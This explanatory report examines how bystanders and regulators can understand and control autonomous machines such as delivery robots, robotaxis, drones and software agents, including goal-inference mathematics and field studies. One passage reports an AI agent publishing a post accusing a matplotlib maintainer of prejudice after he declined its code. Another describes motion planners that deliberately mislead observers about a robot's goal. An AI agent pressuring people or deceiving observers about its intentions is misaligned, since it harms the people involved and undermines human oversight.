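# Human control over autonomous machines that do not communicate their purposes

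## Which machines act among people without saying what they are for?

An autonomous machine is a robot, vehicle, drone or software agent that chooses its own actions for a time without a person directing each one. A software agent is an AI program that carries out tasks through websites, accounts and tools. Delivery robots now use pavements, driverless taxis drive in ordinary traffic, drones fly over gardens, and software agents shop, search and post online. Many of the people who encounter these machines did not order them, cannot instruct them and have not been told why they are there. How much control these people have, directly or through their governments, depends partly on what they can find out about the machines.

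Delivery robots carry groceries and fast food through city streets, steering by cameras, sensors and GPS. In June 2026 the Ghanaian news site MyJoyOnline reported that a man in Chicago had thought the ones on his street were "kind of neat" until he and his family had to dodge one on a walk. The family knew roughly what it was, but people who meet a robot this way cannot tell where it is going, whether it is carrying food or heading back empty, whether its cameras are keeping a recording of them, or how to make it stop. Councillors in Glendale, California, told the same reporters that robots had appeared there without warning and that at first they did not know which company was supplying them.

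The operator is the company or person who runs the machine and could instruct or withdraw it. The brand name on a machine does not always identify its operator. The Uber Eats robots in Sheffield, England, for example, come from Starship Technologies. A bystander is someone who is present where a machine operates but is neither its user nor its operator. A person who orders dinner by robot is a user that evening and a bystander the next morning, when another customer's robot passes. Bystanders are the larger group. Fortune (2025) quoted Burk Chun, a co-founder of the delivery company Serve Robotics, as expecting more people to walk beside the robots than will ever receive a delivery from one.

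Research on human-robot interaction was late to consider people who find themselves near a robot without seeking it out. *The Forgotten in HRI* (2020), the outline of a one-day workshop at the field's ACM/IEEE conference, said this was because most of the work had taken place in laboratories. Researchers can control what happens there, but they recruit the participants, brief them and place them in front of the robot, so in effect everyone in the room is a user. The paper proposed the name "incidentally copresent persons" for the people this leaves out, and took delivery robots in cities as its working scenario. "Forgotten" is slightly too strong, since the paper's reference list includes a 2010 study of robots that asked passers-by for directions.

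### Three levels of purpose

A bystander who wonders what a machine is for might want to know its next move (what it will do in the next few seconds), its task (the job it is doing), or its deployer's purpose (the reason someone put it there).

| Machine | Next move | Task | Deployer's purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery robot | Roll off the kerb or wait | Take a meal to a customer | Earn delivery and branding revenue |
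| Driverless taxi | Pull out or give way | Fetch a rider | Sell rides and open new territory |
| Drone | Hover, descend or fly on | Complete one leg of a delivery | Build a citywide delivery service |
| Software agent | Open a login page | Check the status of an order | Spare its user the chore |

Knowing one of these does not give an observer the others. When a robotaxi from Alphabet's Waymo slows at a junction with its indicator on, it is about as easy to read as any other car. But a pedestrian who sees it go by empty cannot tell whether it is on its way to a customer or has no ride assigned. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports, using figures published by the state's Public Utilities Commission, that 47.9% of the miles Waymo drove in California in the third quarter of 2026 had no rider aboard. Waymo presumably knows why empty miles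 rose, but Hubbard could not determine the reason from the data. He suggested that the fleet might be growing ahead of demand, that Waymo might be preparing for new territory, or that its cars might still be badly distributed after a pause in freeway driving.

When a machine stalls, people may know what it is for but not what it will do next. During a large power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, traffic signals went dark and Waymo cars stopped in the road. A driver stuck behind one could see that it was a taxi but couldn't tell whether it would move in two seconds or in twenty minutes. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing for legislators, describes that episode and repeats an earlier complaint from San Francisco's transportation authority that unplanned stops by driverless cars had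 lasted from minutes to hours.

People can easily guess a drone's general job, but not what a particular flight is for. Walsh (2026) notes in *Zipline Seeks FAA Approval For 130,000 Daily Drone Deliveries In Arizona* that a single delivery by the drone company Zipline can involve three separate flights. Someone who correctly guesses that a drone overhead is involved in a delivery still does not know which of these flights they are seeing.

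The task of a delivery robot is usually clear, but the business behind it is much less so. In Benzinga's *Serve Robotics Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*, the company tells investors about revenue from branding and a new line of business selling its robot AI to other firms. This information is public, but a pedestrian would not look for it in an earnings call.

The gap between what a machine visibly does and what is known of its purpose is widest online. A website receives every request an agent makes as text, so the agent's actions there are completely visible. Yet Help Net Security's *Nearly two-thirds of tested websites fail every bot test* (2026) points out that a single request may not reveal what the visitor wants. An authorised assistant checking on an order can at first look like a bot trying to get into someone's account. Crawlers, the programs that fetch web pages in bulk, raise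 a similar difficulty about how the pages will be used later. Aaj Tak's Hindi-language report *इंटरनेट पर अब रोबोट्स का राज!* explains that some crawlers now serve search engines, AI agents and the training of AI models at once, and a page's publisher cannot tell from a visit which of these uses the page will serve.

In February 2026, an account run by an AI agent offered a small performance improvement to matplotlib, a widely used charting library for the programming language Python. When Scott Shambaugh, one of the library's maintainers, declined it, the agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written accusing him of prejudice (Willison, 2026). Shambaugh could read the code, the post and the exchange that led to it, but he could not see who had set the agent running or what they wanted from it. The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents*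 reported that the agent was still active and that nobody had claimed responsibility. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, lists the deployer as unknown, although the same entry links to a later post under the heading "The Operator Came Forward".

### Why a machine gives no account of itself

Some machines have no way to communicate with the people around them. California's 2018 rules for driverless testing required a link that let passengers and a remote operator talk to each other, and a 2024 state law added two-way voice communication for first responders on certain vehicles. The California State Assembly briefing mentions no equivalent for pedestrians. A remote operator may know why a car has stopped but have no way to tell a pedestrian in front of it.

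In other cases, the operator has the information but chooses to withhold it. Waymo does not publish the exact size of its fleet, so *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) relies on Bloomberg's attempt at a city-by-city breakdown. The public version of Waymo's California filing also redacts the number of trips in each census tract, so residents can learn that their neighbourhood is inside the reported area but not how many rides happen there. A company may have decent reasons for withholding this information, most obviously competition, but a regulator could require disclosure.

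The hardest case is a machine whose behaviour nobody can explain, at least at the time. In October 2021 a Pony.ai test vehicle hit a road divider and a traffic sign. Federal investigators later found that tiny rounding errors had combined in a rare way and that a diagnostic function could have mistaken a harmless discrepancy for an error about the car's location. The driving system shut itself down less than 2.5 seconds before the collision. No loudspeaker or disclosure rule could have given a bystander this explanation on the day, because nobody had it yet. This was a fairly traditional software fault, the kind engineers can trace to a line of code. Much of the perception in current driving systems comes from neural networks, whose behaviour depends on very large numbers of learned values, so investigators may never find a cause they can put into words.

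Silence and opacity are separate problems. A machine is silent when someone knows what it is for but bystanders do not, which a display, a phone line or a legal duty to disclose could fix. It is opaque when nobody has a usable answer to give. Bystanders cannot tell which problem they are facing, which is one reason complaints about "unexplained" machines mix demands that a company could meet quickly with demands that its engineers do not know how to meet.

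### What people need from a machine, and who controls it

Three terms from research on teams of people and machines are useful here. Observability means others can see a machine's status, intentions and knowledge. Predictability means they can rely on its behaviour when planning their own. Directability means they can change what it does.

These ideas were developed for teammates, who share a goal and usually get some training, so they must be simplified before they apply to a family on a walk. The family needs some sign that the robot has detected them, enough regularity to get past it without stopping, and a way to make it move if it is blocking a wheelchair. They do not need to know its route plan. How much of each property they need depends on the machine. Hindustan Times' *Robots could soon be delivering your pizza* gives a Starship robot's weight as 35 kg and its top speed as 6 km/h.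 Misjudging what such a robot will do is far more often a nuisance than a danger, but the same mistake about a two-tonne car can kill. The properties are also independent of each other. A slow robot that always keeps to the right is predictable without a display, and a machine with excellent displays may ignore everyone who speaks to it. Legibility, meaning how quickly and confidently an observer can infer a machine's goal from its behaviour, is one way to get observability without adding equipment.

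Directability also depends on who is directing. Bystanders have very little control. In 2023 activists in California found that they could immobilise a driverless car by putting a traffic cone on its bonnet, but this could only stop the car. Officials have more control, because under the 2024 law an emergency official can move the vehicle or have it moved, and can send the manufacturer a message directing its cars to keep out of an area. Since January 2026 the police have also been able to issue the manufacturer with a notice when a car appears to break a traffic rule.

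The operator has the most immediate control. Waymo's remote staff handled 161,824 stops in California in the third quarter of 2026, about four for every hundred rides by Hubbard's figures. GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from 'edge cases,' scientists say* reports that people monitoring Chicago's delivery robots can step in when something goes wrong. Governments control whole fleets over longer periods. Until April 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles could only suspend or revoke a permit, but it can now also reduce the number of cars, the area or the hours of operation.

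None of these kinds of control can replace another. A permit condition gives no immediate help to the family on the pavement, and an operator's stop button helps them only if the operator is watching and agrees that the robot should stop. Governments also struggle to observe what the machines do. Before the 2026 rules required reports, the department learned about immobilised cars only from social media and the news.

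### How common the machines are

Driverless taxis have the best figures, because a regulator collects some of them. Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, or about 51,000 a day. Ramirez's *Waymo plans to quintuple fleet to 20,000, Semafor reports*, which relays a news site's unnamed sources, puts the company's total fleet at about 4,000 cars in 15 US cities in October, with a plan for 20,000 by the end of 2027. UA.News' *Waymo aims for 20,000 robotaxis by end of 2027* reports more than half a million paid rides a week. California's roughly 357,000 a week would be a large majority of those, and people in most American cities have still never had to work out what one of these cars is doing.

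The Chinese search company Baidu runs a rival service, Apollo Go. It had a presence in 30 cities by October 2026 and drove about 34 million autonomous kilometres in the third quarter, according to *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026), a Chinese-language report on the company's results. The 30 cities include some outside China and some where the public cannot hail a car with nobody in it, such as London, where Baidu was still testing.

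Most of the numbers on delivery robots come from the companies. Starship Technologies (2026) claimed more than 3,000 robots at over 300 locations in eight countries. Hindustan Times reports that Starship had 2,414 robots in 2025, up from 127 in 2018, so the newer claim is plausible if the fleet kept growing at about that pace. Chicago, where the robots have caused considerable political trouble, had only about 100, from two companies. MyJoyOnline cites a forecast of 2.1 million delivery robots worldwide by 2034. That is roughly 700 times Starship's present fleet, and the forecast is best read as a guess.

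Zipline wants permission to make up to 130,000 drone deliveries a day across the Phoenix and Tucson areas. Walsh found that figure in a draft environmental assessment from the Federal Aviation Administration, the US aviation regulator. It is the scale the company is planning for, not the number of drones flying over Phoenix now.

Counts of software agents are the least reliable. Tech Times' *Bot Traffic Passes Humans Online* (2026) reported that in June 2026 the chief executive of Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects traffic for many websites, said automated systems made 57.5% of requests for web content. That figure covers all automation, including search crawlers, which have existed for decades. In April, Cloudflare had put automated traffic on its network at about 32%, and so large a jump in two months suggests that the two figures may measure different things. DataDome, which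 sells protection against bots, put the share at about 26.5% across more than 75,000 customer sites over the year to June.

Estimates of growth disagree even more. Daily requests from AI agents on Cloudflare's network rose by over 1,700% in a year, according to Infobae's *Cloudflare reporta más tráfico de agentes IA que de humanos* (2026), while DataDome reports an 82.3% rise in traffic from agents and AI crawlers combined. Requests are a poor guide to the number of agents, since one agent comparing products may visit thousands of sites where a person would visit five. DataDome also found that AI traffic to login pages grew more than eightfold in the first half of 2026, which probably matters more to anyone with an online account.

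## How far can an observer work out a machine's goal by watching it?

People who share a street with one of these machines can usually judge its goal only from its behaviour. They watch which way it turns and guess where it is heading, as they would with a stranger. Psychologists who study how people interpret actions think such guesses depend on expecting others to act efficiently. If a man walks straight towards a bus stop, an observer assumes he wants a bus, because that would be an odd route to anywhere else. *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, Dragan's 2015 doctoral thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, cites evidence that infants show surprise when someone pursues a goal inefficiently, and that people also expect robots to act efficiently.

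Roboticists have developed a way to calculate where a machine is probably going from the path it takes. The observer starts with a list of possible destinations and a prior probability for each, meaning how likely it seemed before the machine moved. As the machine moves, the observer works out how wasteful its path so far would be if it were heading to each destination. The observer then shifts probability from destinations that make the path look wasteful to those that make it look sensible. This is Bayesian reasoning, which updates each belief according to how well it predicted the evidence.

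### The formula and a worked example

A version that researchers still use comes from Dragan and Srinivasa, in *Generating Legible Motion*, a 2013 conference paper:

$$P(G \mid \xi_{S\to Q}) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\frac{\exp\left(-C[\xi_{S\to Q}] - V_G(Q)\right)}{\exp\left(-V_G(S)\right)}\,P(G)$$

S is where the machine started, Q is where it is now, and ξ with the subscript S→Q is the path it took between them. G is a candidate goal and P(G) is its prior. The left-hand side is the probability of that goal given the path. C is the total distance, time, energy or other quantity that the observer thinks the machine economises on, measured along the path so far. V_G(Q) is the smallest total needed to reach the goal from Q, and V_G(S) is the smallest total needed from the start. The exponential function, exp, gives each goal a weight, which is divided by about 2.7 for each unit the machine would have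 wasted if that were its goal. Z is the sum of the weights, each multiplied by its prior, over every goal on the list. Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

In her thesis, Dragan derives this formula from a fuller calculation that adds up every route the machine could take, with higher-cost routes exponentially less likely. The formula keeps only the lowest-cost route to each goal. This approximation works well when the cost function is quadratic and is rougher otherwise.

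Suppose a robot in a lobby is heading for one of two doors, each 10 metres from where it started. It has travelled 4 metres and is now 6.5 metres from door A and 8 metres from door B. A trip to A would therefore total 10.5 metres, only 0.5 more than the direct route, while a trip to B would total 12 metres, 2 more than the direct route. If the observer thought the doors equally likely at the start, the probability that the robot is heading for A is now about 82%.

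Then the observer notices door C. It also cost 10 from the start, and the robot is now 6.2 away from it.

| Door | Total cost of the trip | Waste | exp(−waste) | Probability with two doors | Probability with three doors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10.5 | 0.5 | 0.607 | 82% | 39% |
| B | 12.0 | 2.0 | 0.135 | 18% | 9% |
| C | 10.2 | 0.2 | 0.819 | not on the list | 52% |

A has dropped from near-certainty to second place, though the robot has done nothing new. Priors can have as large an effect. If the list had only doors A and B, an observer who knew that four in five robots go to B would give A a probability of about 53% after watching the same movement.

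The 4 that the robot has already spent doesn't affect any of these figures, because it appears in the weight of every door and cancels when the observer divides by Z. If the robot had spent 40 going round in circles before reaching the same spot, the formula would still give A 82%. A person watching it circle would soon wonder what it was doing, but the formula only ranks the listed goals against each other and doesn't check whether any of them explains the path well.

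### Why the clearest path is not the expected one

The same cost can be used in the other direction. An observer who already knows the goal can ask what path to expect, and the answer is the cheapest one. Predictability is how well behaviour matches this expectation, and Dragan and Srinivasa score it as exp(−C[ξ]), where ξ is now the whole path. Legibility is about how early the observer can identify the goal, and its score is

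$$\text{Legibility}[\xi] = \frac{\int P(G_R \mid \xi_{S\to\xi(t)})\, f(t)\,dt}{\int f(t)\,dt}$$

Here G_R is the machine's real goal, ξ(t) is its position at time t, and f(t) is the weight given to each moment. The score is an average of the probability that the observer gives to the real goal, weighted towards the start of the trip. A common choice is f(t) = T − t, where T is the length of the trip, so the weight falls steadily to zero at the end.

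For example, an observer might judge the robot's goal at three moments, weighted 3, 2 and 1. If the robot takes a direct path, the observer might give the correct door a probability of 50%, then 60%, then 90%, for a score of 0.60. If the robot first swings away from the other door, the probabilities might be 70%, 80% and 90%, for a score of 0.77. The second path is longer, so it is less predictable, but the observer learns more from it while there is still time to step aside.

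Predictability and legibility scores differ most when the possible goals are close together. A straight reach towards the right-hand of two neighbouring cups is also, for most of its length, a nearly straight reach towards the left-hand one. Curving out to the right is slightly less efficient but makes the left-hand cup a much worse explanation of the movement. Dragan scored two such reaches for HERB, a two-armed robot at Carnegie Mellon. The direct reach scored 0.54 for predictability and 0.63 for legibility, and the exaggerated one scored 0.42 and 0.67. Robohub's *Planning robot motions that humans can relate to* (2014) compares this to the way people scribble lecture notes in whatever hand comes easiest but take more care over a letter that a friend has to read.

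Exaggeration has limits. If three goals stand in a row, any swing away from the centre suggests one of the outer two, so the most legible path to the middle goal is the straight one. A robot passing a long row of shopfronts is in roughly this position, because nearly every doorway has others on both sides. Dragan and Srinivasa also found that in a scene with two goals, their software could keep raising the legibility score without limit by making the robot swing wider. This happens because past cost cancels out, so a detour the robot has already made does not lower the score. They capped the cost of the path after tests in which people who watched the widest swings began to think the robot was going to neither goal.

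### Motion that misleads

A planner that can raise the probability an observer assigns to a robot's true goal can also lower it. Dragan's thesis describes three ways to do this. The robot can move to maximise the probability of a decoy goal, alternate between suggesting one goal and another, or keep the two most likely goals as close to equally probable as possible until the end. When there are only two possible goals, the decoy method is the exact reverse of legibility. It was also the most effective of the three in her test with online viewers, who were often confident in a wrong answer.

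*From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (Yammanuru, Lusardi and colleagues, 2026) defines an illegibility score as 1 minus the legibility score. It describes software that plans a single path to be clear to friendly observers and misleading to hostile ones, given which part of the area each can see. The path can go around a hostile observer, or deliberately cross that observer's field of view to give a false impression. The method is intended for warehouse fleets, vehicles and patrol robots, and the paper also mentions military operations and games as settings in which a robot should hide its intentions.

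A robot cannot hide its destination indefinitely. *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (2021) summarises earlier work by Masters and Sardina, who showed that every path has a last deceptive point, after which the real goal is more probable than any other. Once the robot is close enough to its goal, it gains nothing from further deception and may as well go straight there. Someone standing at door A will find out where the robot is going, although perhaps only in the last few metres.

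Most delivery companies have no obvious reason to disguise which door a robot is approaching. But an observer who assumes the robot will take an efficient path to its goal has no defence against an operator who wants to mislead, because the planning software uses that same assumption to compute a decoy path.

### Missing goals, wrong costs and broken machines

Even with an honest operator, the observer needs a complete list of goals, as door C shows. Researchers usually supply the list themselves. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (2026) models how people infer a robot's intention when passing it in a hallway, using only a fixed set of candidate intentions and the cost of the observed path. The paper notes that a map, past behaviour or clues about the task could also inform the inference, but its implementation leaves them out. A short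 list is reasonable in a hallway, where the robot will pass on the left or the right. On a city pavement, the list would include every address, the depot, a charging point and a spot where the robot has been told to wait.

A careful observer might reserve some probability for "something else". But the formula then requires the most efficient route to "something else", which does not exist. The observer has to make up a weight instead, and the answer will depend heavily on it.

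The observer also has to know what the machine minimises when it moves. When Dragan asked five people how they expected HERB to reach for a bottle, she got five different answers. One thought its hand was too big to fit past the neighbouring object without knocking it over, and another expected the arm to move one joint at a time. Pavement robots are probably harder to predict. A robot may take a detour because its map rules out a particular crossing, and a pedestrian who doesn't know that will take the detour as evidence of a different destination.

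An observer's ability to infer the goal also depends on how much of the path they see. *Legibot* (2024), which deals with service robots, counts only the parts of a route within the observer's field of view when calculating legibility, and steers the robot into view where it can. Dragan's method averages over everything the robot might do in hidden stretches, as it does for the future part of the path. Passers-by often meet a robot halfway through its trip and don't know where it started. They can treat the place where they first saw it as the starting point S, but then they have only a few metres of movement from which to infer its goal.

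All of this assumes that the machine moves fairly efficiently toward its goal. In some models, this assumption is adjustable. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020) describes a method that multiplies the waste by a number, β, before taking the exponential. The higher β is, the more efficient the observer expects the machine to be. The two-door example used β = 1. For the same movement, the probability of door A would be 99% at β = 3 and 57% at β = 0.2. An engineer can estimate β from many trips, but someone who has seen the machine only once cannot.

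No value of β deals properly with a breakdown. The method assumes that the machine can always reach every goal from its present position, so, according to the paper, it cannot account for failures that the machine cannot undo. It would still assign a most probable destination to a delivery robot stuck with a wheel over the kerb. A machine that has merely stopped causes a related problem. For the Waymo cars that stood still during the San Francisco power cut, the costs of the remaining routes stayed the same, so the formula would have left every probability unchanged.

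### Goals and mistakes can look the same

An observer who does not assume how competent a machine is cannot work out both its competence and its goal from its behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. Their paper is about AI systems that try to learn what people want, but the proof does not depend on the agent being human.

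One way to model an agent is to divide it into a reward function and a planner. The reward function specifies how much the agent values each action in each situation, and the planner turns those values into behaviour, including any biases and mistakes. Even if an observer knew exactly what the agent would do in every possible situation, that behaviour would be compatible with any reward function, because there is always a possible planner that produces the same behaviour whatever the reward.

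A delivery robot that reliably brings people their meals may have the goal of delivering meals and be good at it. It may instead have the goal of keeping meals away from people and make the worst possible choice at every step. It may have no goal and simply go through these motions, or it may value each separate movement for its own sake. All four explanations fit everything the robot has done and will ever do, so further watching cannot rule any of them out.

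Armstrong and Mindermann tested whether an observer could identify the sensible account by choosing the simplest one. They used the standard mathematical measure of simplicity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. They found that the silly accounts are among the simplest available, because they need little beyond a description of the behaviour. The account with the opposite goal is about as simple as the sensible one, because adding two minus signs, one to the reward and one to the planner, turns one into the other. They also argued, without a proof, that the sensible account of a human being is more complicated than the silly ones, because it has to record which of the person's actions were mistakes and how bad each mistake was. The behaviour alone does not contain that information.

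The result depends on the choice of programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the sensible account has the shortest description, and Armstrong and Mindermann concede this and limit their claim to "reasonable" languages. The loophole seems small, since anyone who designs a language to favour the right answer must already know it.

### What ordinary assumptions can recover

People nevertheless judge each other's aims and errors all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation. These assumptions, which they call normative, are beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People who watch machines can also use what they know about how machines come to exist. A company that builds delivery robots wants them to arrive, and would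 have withdrawn a robot that was trying to fail. Passers-by can therefore ignore the upside-down robot, and the ordinary efficiency calculation works again.

This reply rules out the absurd accounts, but it does not choose between the plausible ones. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a mathematical study of inferring goals from behaviour, Skalse and Abate (2024) start from the fact that several goals can usually produce the same behaviour, even when the observer has the right model of how the agent chooses. They add that for people the model will never be exactly right. This matters more if a small error in the model can cause a large error in the inferred goal, and they work out the conditions for this in several common models. They also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models led to large errors, which shrank as the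 models improved.

Bystanders are likely to misread machines because they base their assumptions on how people behave. A person who hesitates at a kerb is usually checking for traffic. A robot may be doing the same, or it may have lost track of its position or be waiting for an employee in another city to answer a query. The Pony.ai car shut down after a build-up of rounding errors, which has no human counterpart, so common sense about drivers would not have suggested the cause.

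How well the ordinary assumptions work therefore depends on which level of purpose the observer cares about. They work best for predicting the next move, because there are few possibilities (left, right, straight on, stop), physics and engineering keep most machines fairly efficient over a few metres, and the observer can usually correct a wrong guess within seconds. The main exceptions are machines that have stopped or broken down.

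An observer can sometimes work out the task, mostly after seeing a series of actions and not just a stretch of path. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) applies the same model to sequences of actions, giving a high probability to the goals that would make the sequence a rational plan. If a robot waits outside a restaurant, rolls to a block of flats and unlocks its lid for someone who comes down, few tasks other than a meal delivery would explain all those steps. A person who saw only the middle of the trip would have much less evidence. Online, a login request on its own is ambiguous, but the website's owner can learn more if the visitor then looks up one order and leaves, or changes the password and the delivery address.

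*Goal Recognition over Imperfect Domain Models* (2020) compares this kind of inference to the "but-for" test of causation. A goal explains a behaviour if the agent would not have behaved that way without the goal. The deployer's purpose usually fails this test. Suppose a pedestrian thinks that a company may run its robot to earn delivery fees, to sell advertising on its sides, or to collect street data for software it can license. Each purpose requires the robot to take a meal to a customer by a sensible route, so all three predict its path equally well. Under Bayes' rule, the pedestrian's prior probabilities for the three purposes therefore stay the same, however long the pedestrian watches.

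Watching a machine helps to identify its purpose only where the possible purposes would lead to different behaviour. If a robot spent every afternoon circling a busy square with no food in it, that would be decent evidence that its purpose was advertising. Skalse and Abate mention earlier work showing that observations from several environments can reduce the ambiguity, so a city official who compared the routes of a whole fleet could learn more than someone who saw one robot go by. Even that may not be enough, since Hubbard had a regulator's count of Waymo's empty miles across California and still couldn't tell why they had risen.

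## What do people do when they meet a machine that does not explain itself?

Most people who meet a robot on a pavement never learn why it is there, but they still have to get past it. In the hundreds of encounters researchers have watched and filmed, the person usually steps aside, perhaps glances back, and walks on. The robots depend on these small movements to finish their trips.

Three studies observed machines that companies or an airport were already running. Pelikan, Reeves and Cantarutti (2023), in *Encountering Autonomous Robots on Public Streets*, filmed Starship's delivery robots in Milton Keynes and Northampton, England. The researchers sometimes ordered coffee so they could follow a robot from the café to the drop-off. Weinberg, Dwyer and colleagues (2023), in *Sharing the Sidewalk*, watched a six-month trial of delivery robots that the city of Pittsburgh, Pennsylvania, ran with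 the start-up Kiwibot. Brown, Pelikan and Broth (2026), in *Walking with Robots*, filmed two floor-cleaning robots in a large European airport.

In two other studies, researchers sat nearby and drove robots by remote control while passers-by thought the robots were autonomous. This is called the Wizard of Oz method. Bu, Fischer and Ju (2025), in *Making Sense of Robots in Public Spaces*, sent two motorised rubbish bins around Astor Place, a plaza in Manhattan. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Peek into the 'White-Box'*, drove a mock delivery robot up to a puddle on a university campus in Sydney, pretended it was stuck, and waited to see who would help.

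| Study | Machines | Material | Who controlled the movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pelikan and colleagues | Starship delivery robots | About 12 hours of video from three days; no count of encounters | The company's system, with staff monitoring remotely |
| Weinberg and colleagues | Kiwibot delivery robots, at most three at a time | 25 hours of observation over 16 visits; 8 short interviews; no count of encounters | The company's system, with an operator nearby or remote |
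| Bu and colleagues | Two motorised bins, one for recycling | 274 interactions; interviews with 65 people or groups | Hidden research assistants |
| Yu and colleagues | One mock delivery robot | 15.5 hours in three places; 29 instances of help; 45 interviews | Hidden researchers |
| Brown and colleagues | Two cleaning robots | 6 hours of video; 40 episodes chosen for close study | The robots' software, with cleaners taking over when necessary |

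This material helps show how an encounter unfolds, but it is a poor basis for estimating how often anything happens, because both video teams picked clips to illustrate something. Novelty is also a problem, since most people in Astor Place were meeting the bins for the first time. Two weeks was too short to find out whether regulars would come to like the bins or tire of them.

The researchers' presence may also have changed what people did. At the airport, the team walked close to the robot with cameras and a member of the cleaning staff, which probably discouraged people from kicking it. In the two Wizard of Oz studies, the person steering the robot with a joystick could recognise a wave or a toddler, which an autonomous robot might not. These two studies are decent evidence of how people treat a machine they believe to be autonomous, but weak evidence of how a real one would behave towards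 them.

### How the robot gets through

Pelikan and colleagues use the term "accommodation work" for the small jobs that people on the street do for a robot. One of their recordings shows about ten seconds of it. A worker bringing food to a restaurant has a trolley on the pavement and is putting a traffic cone in front of an open basement door when a Starship robot approaches. The worker looks at the robot, pulls the trolley back and waits to place the cone.

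The robot stops, then turns right. The worker keeps watching it and shifts position. As the robot rolls forward, the worker pulls the trolley further in to widen the gap. The robot moves briefly left, then makes a larger turn to the right. As it heads towards the trolley, the worker pulls in the front end too. Once there is enough room, the worker returns to the cones but looks round again to check that the robot is clearing the trolley. Meanwhile, other pedestrians steer around the robot.

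The worker moved the trolley three times and delayed guarding an open basement door for a robot's delivery to somebody else. The customer, who follows the order on a phone, would have seen none of this. An observer counting dramatic incidents would also have missed it, because nobody spoke to the robot, touched it or complained.

Elsewhere in the same footage, two people walking side by side drop into single file and squeeze past a lamp post. Another pedestrian, caught between a robot and a post, turns sideways and lifts a bag out of the way. Someone stops to press the button at a pedestrian crossing for a waiting robot. People often do most of these things for each other, but they expect something in return, if only that the other person will hurry up. A window cleaner stops work and makes room for a robot, which seems to slow down when it reaches the gap. The cleaner says "hurry up" and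 gives it a little kick.

Accommodation also fails when people cannot tell what the robot is about to do. A pedestrian walking behind a Starship robot nearly fell over it when it braked on some floor markings, with no visible obstacle ahead. At the airport, a cleaning robot halted directly in front of a couple and a mother with her child. Everyone stopped, and when the robot did nothing for a few seconds, the people started to walk around it. It then set off again, turning slightly towards the mother and child, and she had to pull the child almost into a run to get past.

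Brown and colleagues call this the "halting problem", which is unrelated to the computer science problem of the same name. A person who stops in someone's path is usually giving way, so the travellers had reason to think, wrongly, that the robot was letting them go first.

Sometimes people make room and the robot does not use it. Another airport clip shows a cleaning robot heading for the gap between the first and second people in a café queue. The man at the front steps forward, the two women behind him step back, and all three stare at the robot while it wiggles from side to side. One of the women widens the gap further. The robot spins its steering wheel fully one way and then the other, turns, and goes around the queue, so that the last person has to move out of its way again. A traveller would have seen at a glance that these people were waiting to be served and that only a counter was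 beyond them.

The same difficulty arose outside a toilet, where a robot cleaned back and forth between travellers and their luggage before stopping in front of the door. Another robot was working in an empty area at a gate when a plane arrived. It got stuck in the crowd, and the cleaning supervisor had to drive it away. Cleaners also positioned and maintained the robots, and sometimes went over floors the robots had already cleaned. Brown and colleagues accept that the robots saved the staff time, but point out that looking after the robots had become part of the job.

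The airport robots mostly avoided collisions and delayed each person by only a few seconds. Brown and colleagues argue that these small frustrations add up and will become a real obstruction if robots become common. The frustrations do seem to add up, but whether they become an obstruction depends on whether the robots improve faster than their numbers grow, and six hours of video is not enough to predict that.

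Pelikan and colleagues also warn that people who accommodate a robot do not necessarily accept it. Someone who steps aside for one every morning may also sign a petition to ban it. A company that judged public opinion by how many of its robots arrived on time would miss this opposition.

### What people ask

In New York, people wanted to know who the robotic bins belonged to and why they were in the plaza. They wondered whether the bins were a joke, an art project, a student project or something the city planned to introduce. Fourteen people raised privacy concerns about the cameras, and people often asked whether the bins were recording and who could see the footage. Bu and colleagues found almost no curiosity about how the robots worked or how fast they could go.

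People often looked for a human before they dealt with the machine. Some in Astor Place scanned the plaza for an owner as soon as they noticed a bin moving by itself. In Sydney, one passer-by kept looking around while a companion interacted with the robot, and later explained that they had thought someone was testing it and wanted to find the person in charge. In both cases they were right that there was a hidden human, but in ordinary service the person in charge may be in another city.

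When nobody appeared, people found answers in the robots' movements. When someone asked a bin whether it wanted rubbish and it wobbled on bumpy ground, the wobble seemed to mean yes. A slow response looked like a refusal. When one bin bumped the other to free it, a girl asked whether they were fighting. Mistaking a rubbish bin's wobble for a yes does no harm, but reading movements this way is riskier around a stopped vehicle.

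Bu and colleagues argue that people first decide what a robot's deployment is about and only then how to behave towards the robot. Three of their cases fit this well. A French couple who thought the robot bins were a prank played along. A woman who approved of the idea, because New Yorkers leave rubbish on tables, carefully showed a stranger how to use one. A man who disliked what he saw followed a bin around, asking passers-by who was responsible. After one passer-by said "I love them", he pulled the bin over and walked off.

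The paper's explanation is that the man associated the bin with surveillance. That is a guess, since motor noise covered most of what he said and nobody interviewed him. A larger gap in the argument is that the researchers deliberately explained nothing to anyone before the encounter, so they could not compare people who knew who had deployed the bins with people who didn't. Their evidence supports the claim that people act on their own theory of why a robot is there, but it cannot show whether the man would have left the bin standing if a sign had told him that it belonged to Cornell University.

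The Pittsburgh trial shows how such theories spread. One of three women at a bus stop told the others that the robot carried pizza, and another asked who owned it and whether it would stay permanently. A house painter had heard that the robots delivered mail for the post office, which was false. His colleague thought they all had cameras and that somebody would know if he touched one. The city had put out press releases, kept a website and held ten public events. Each robot also had a QR code on top, but people had to stand over the robot while it was stationary to scan it, and the researchers never saw anyone try.

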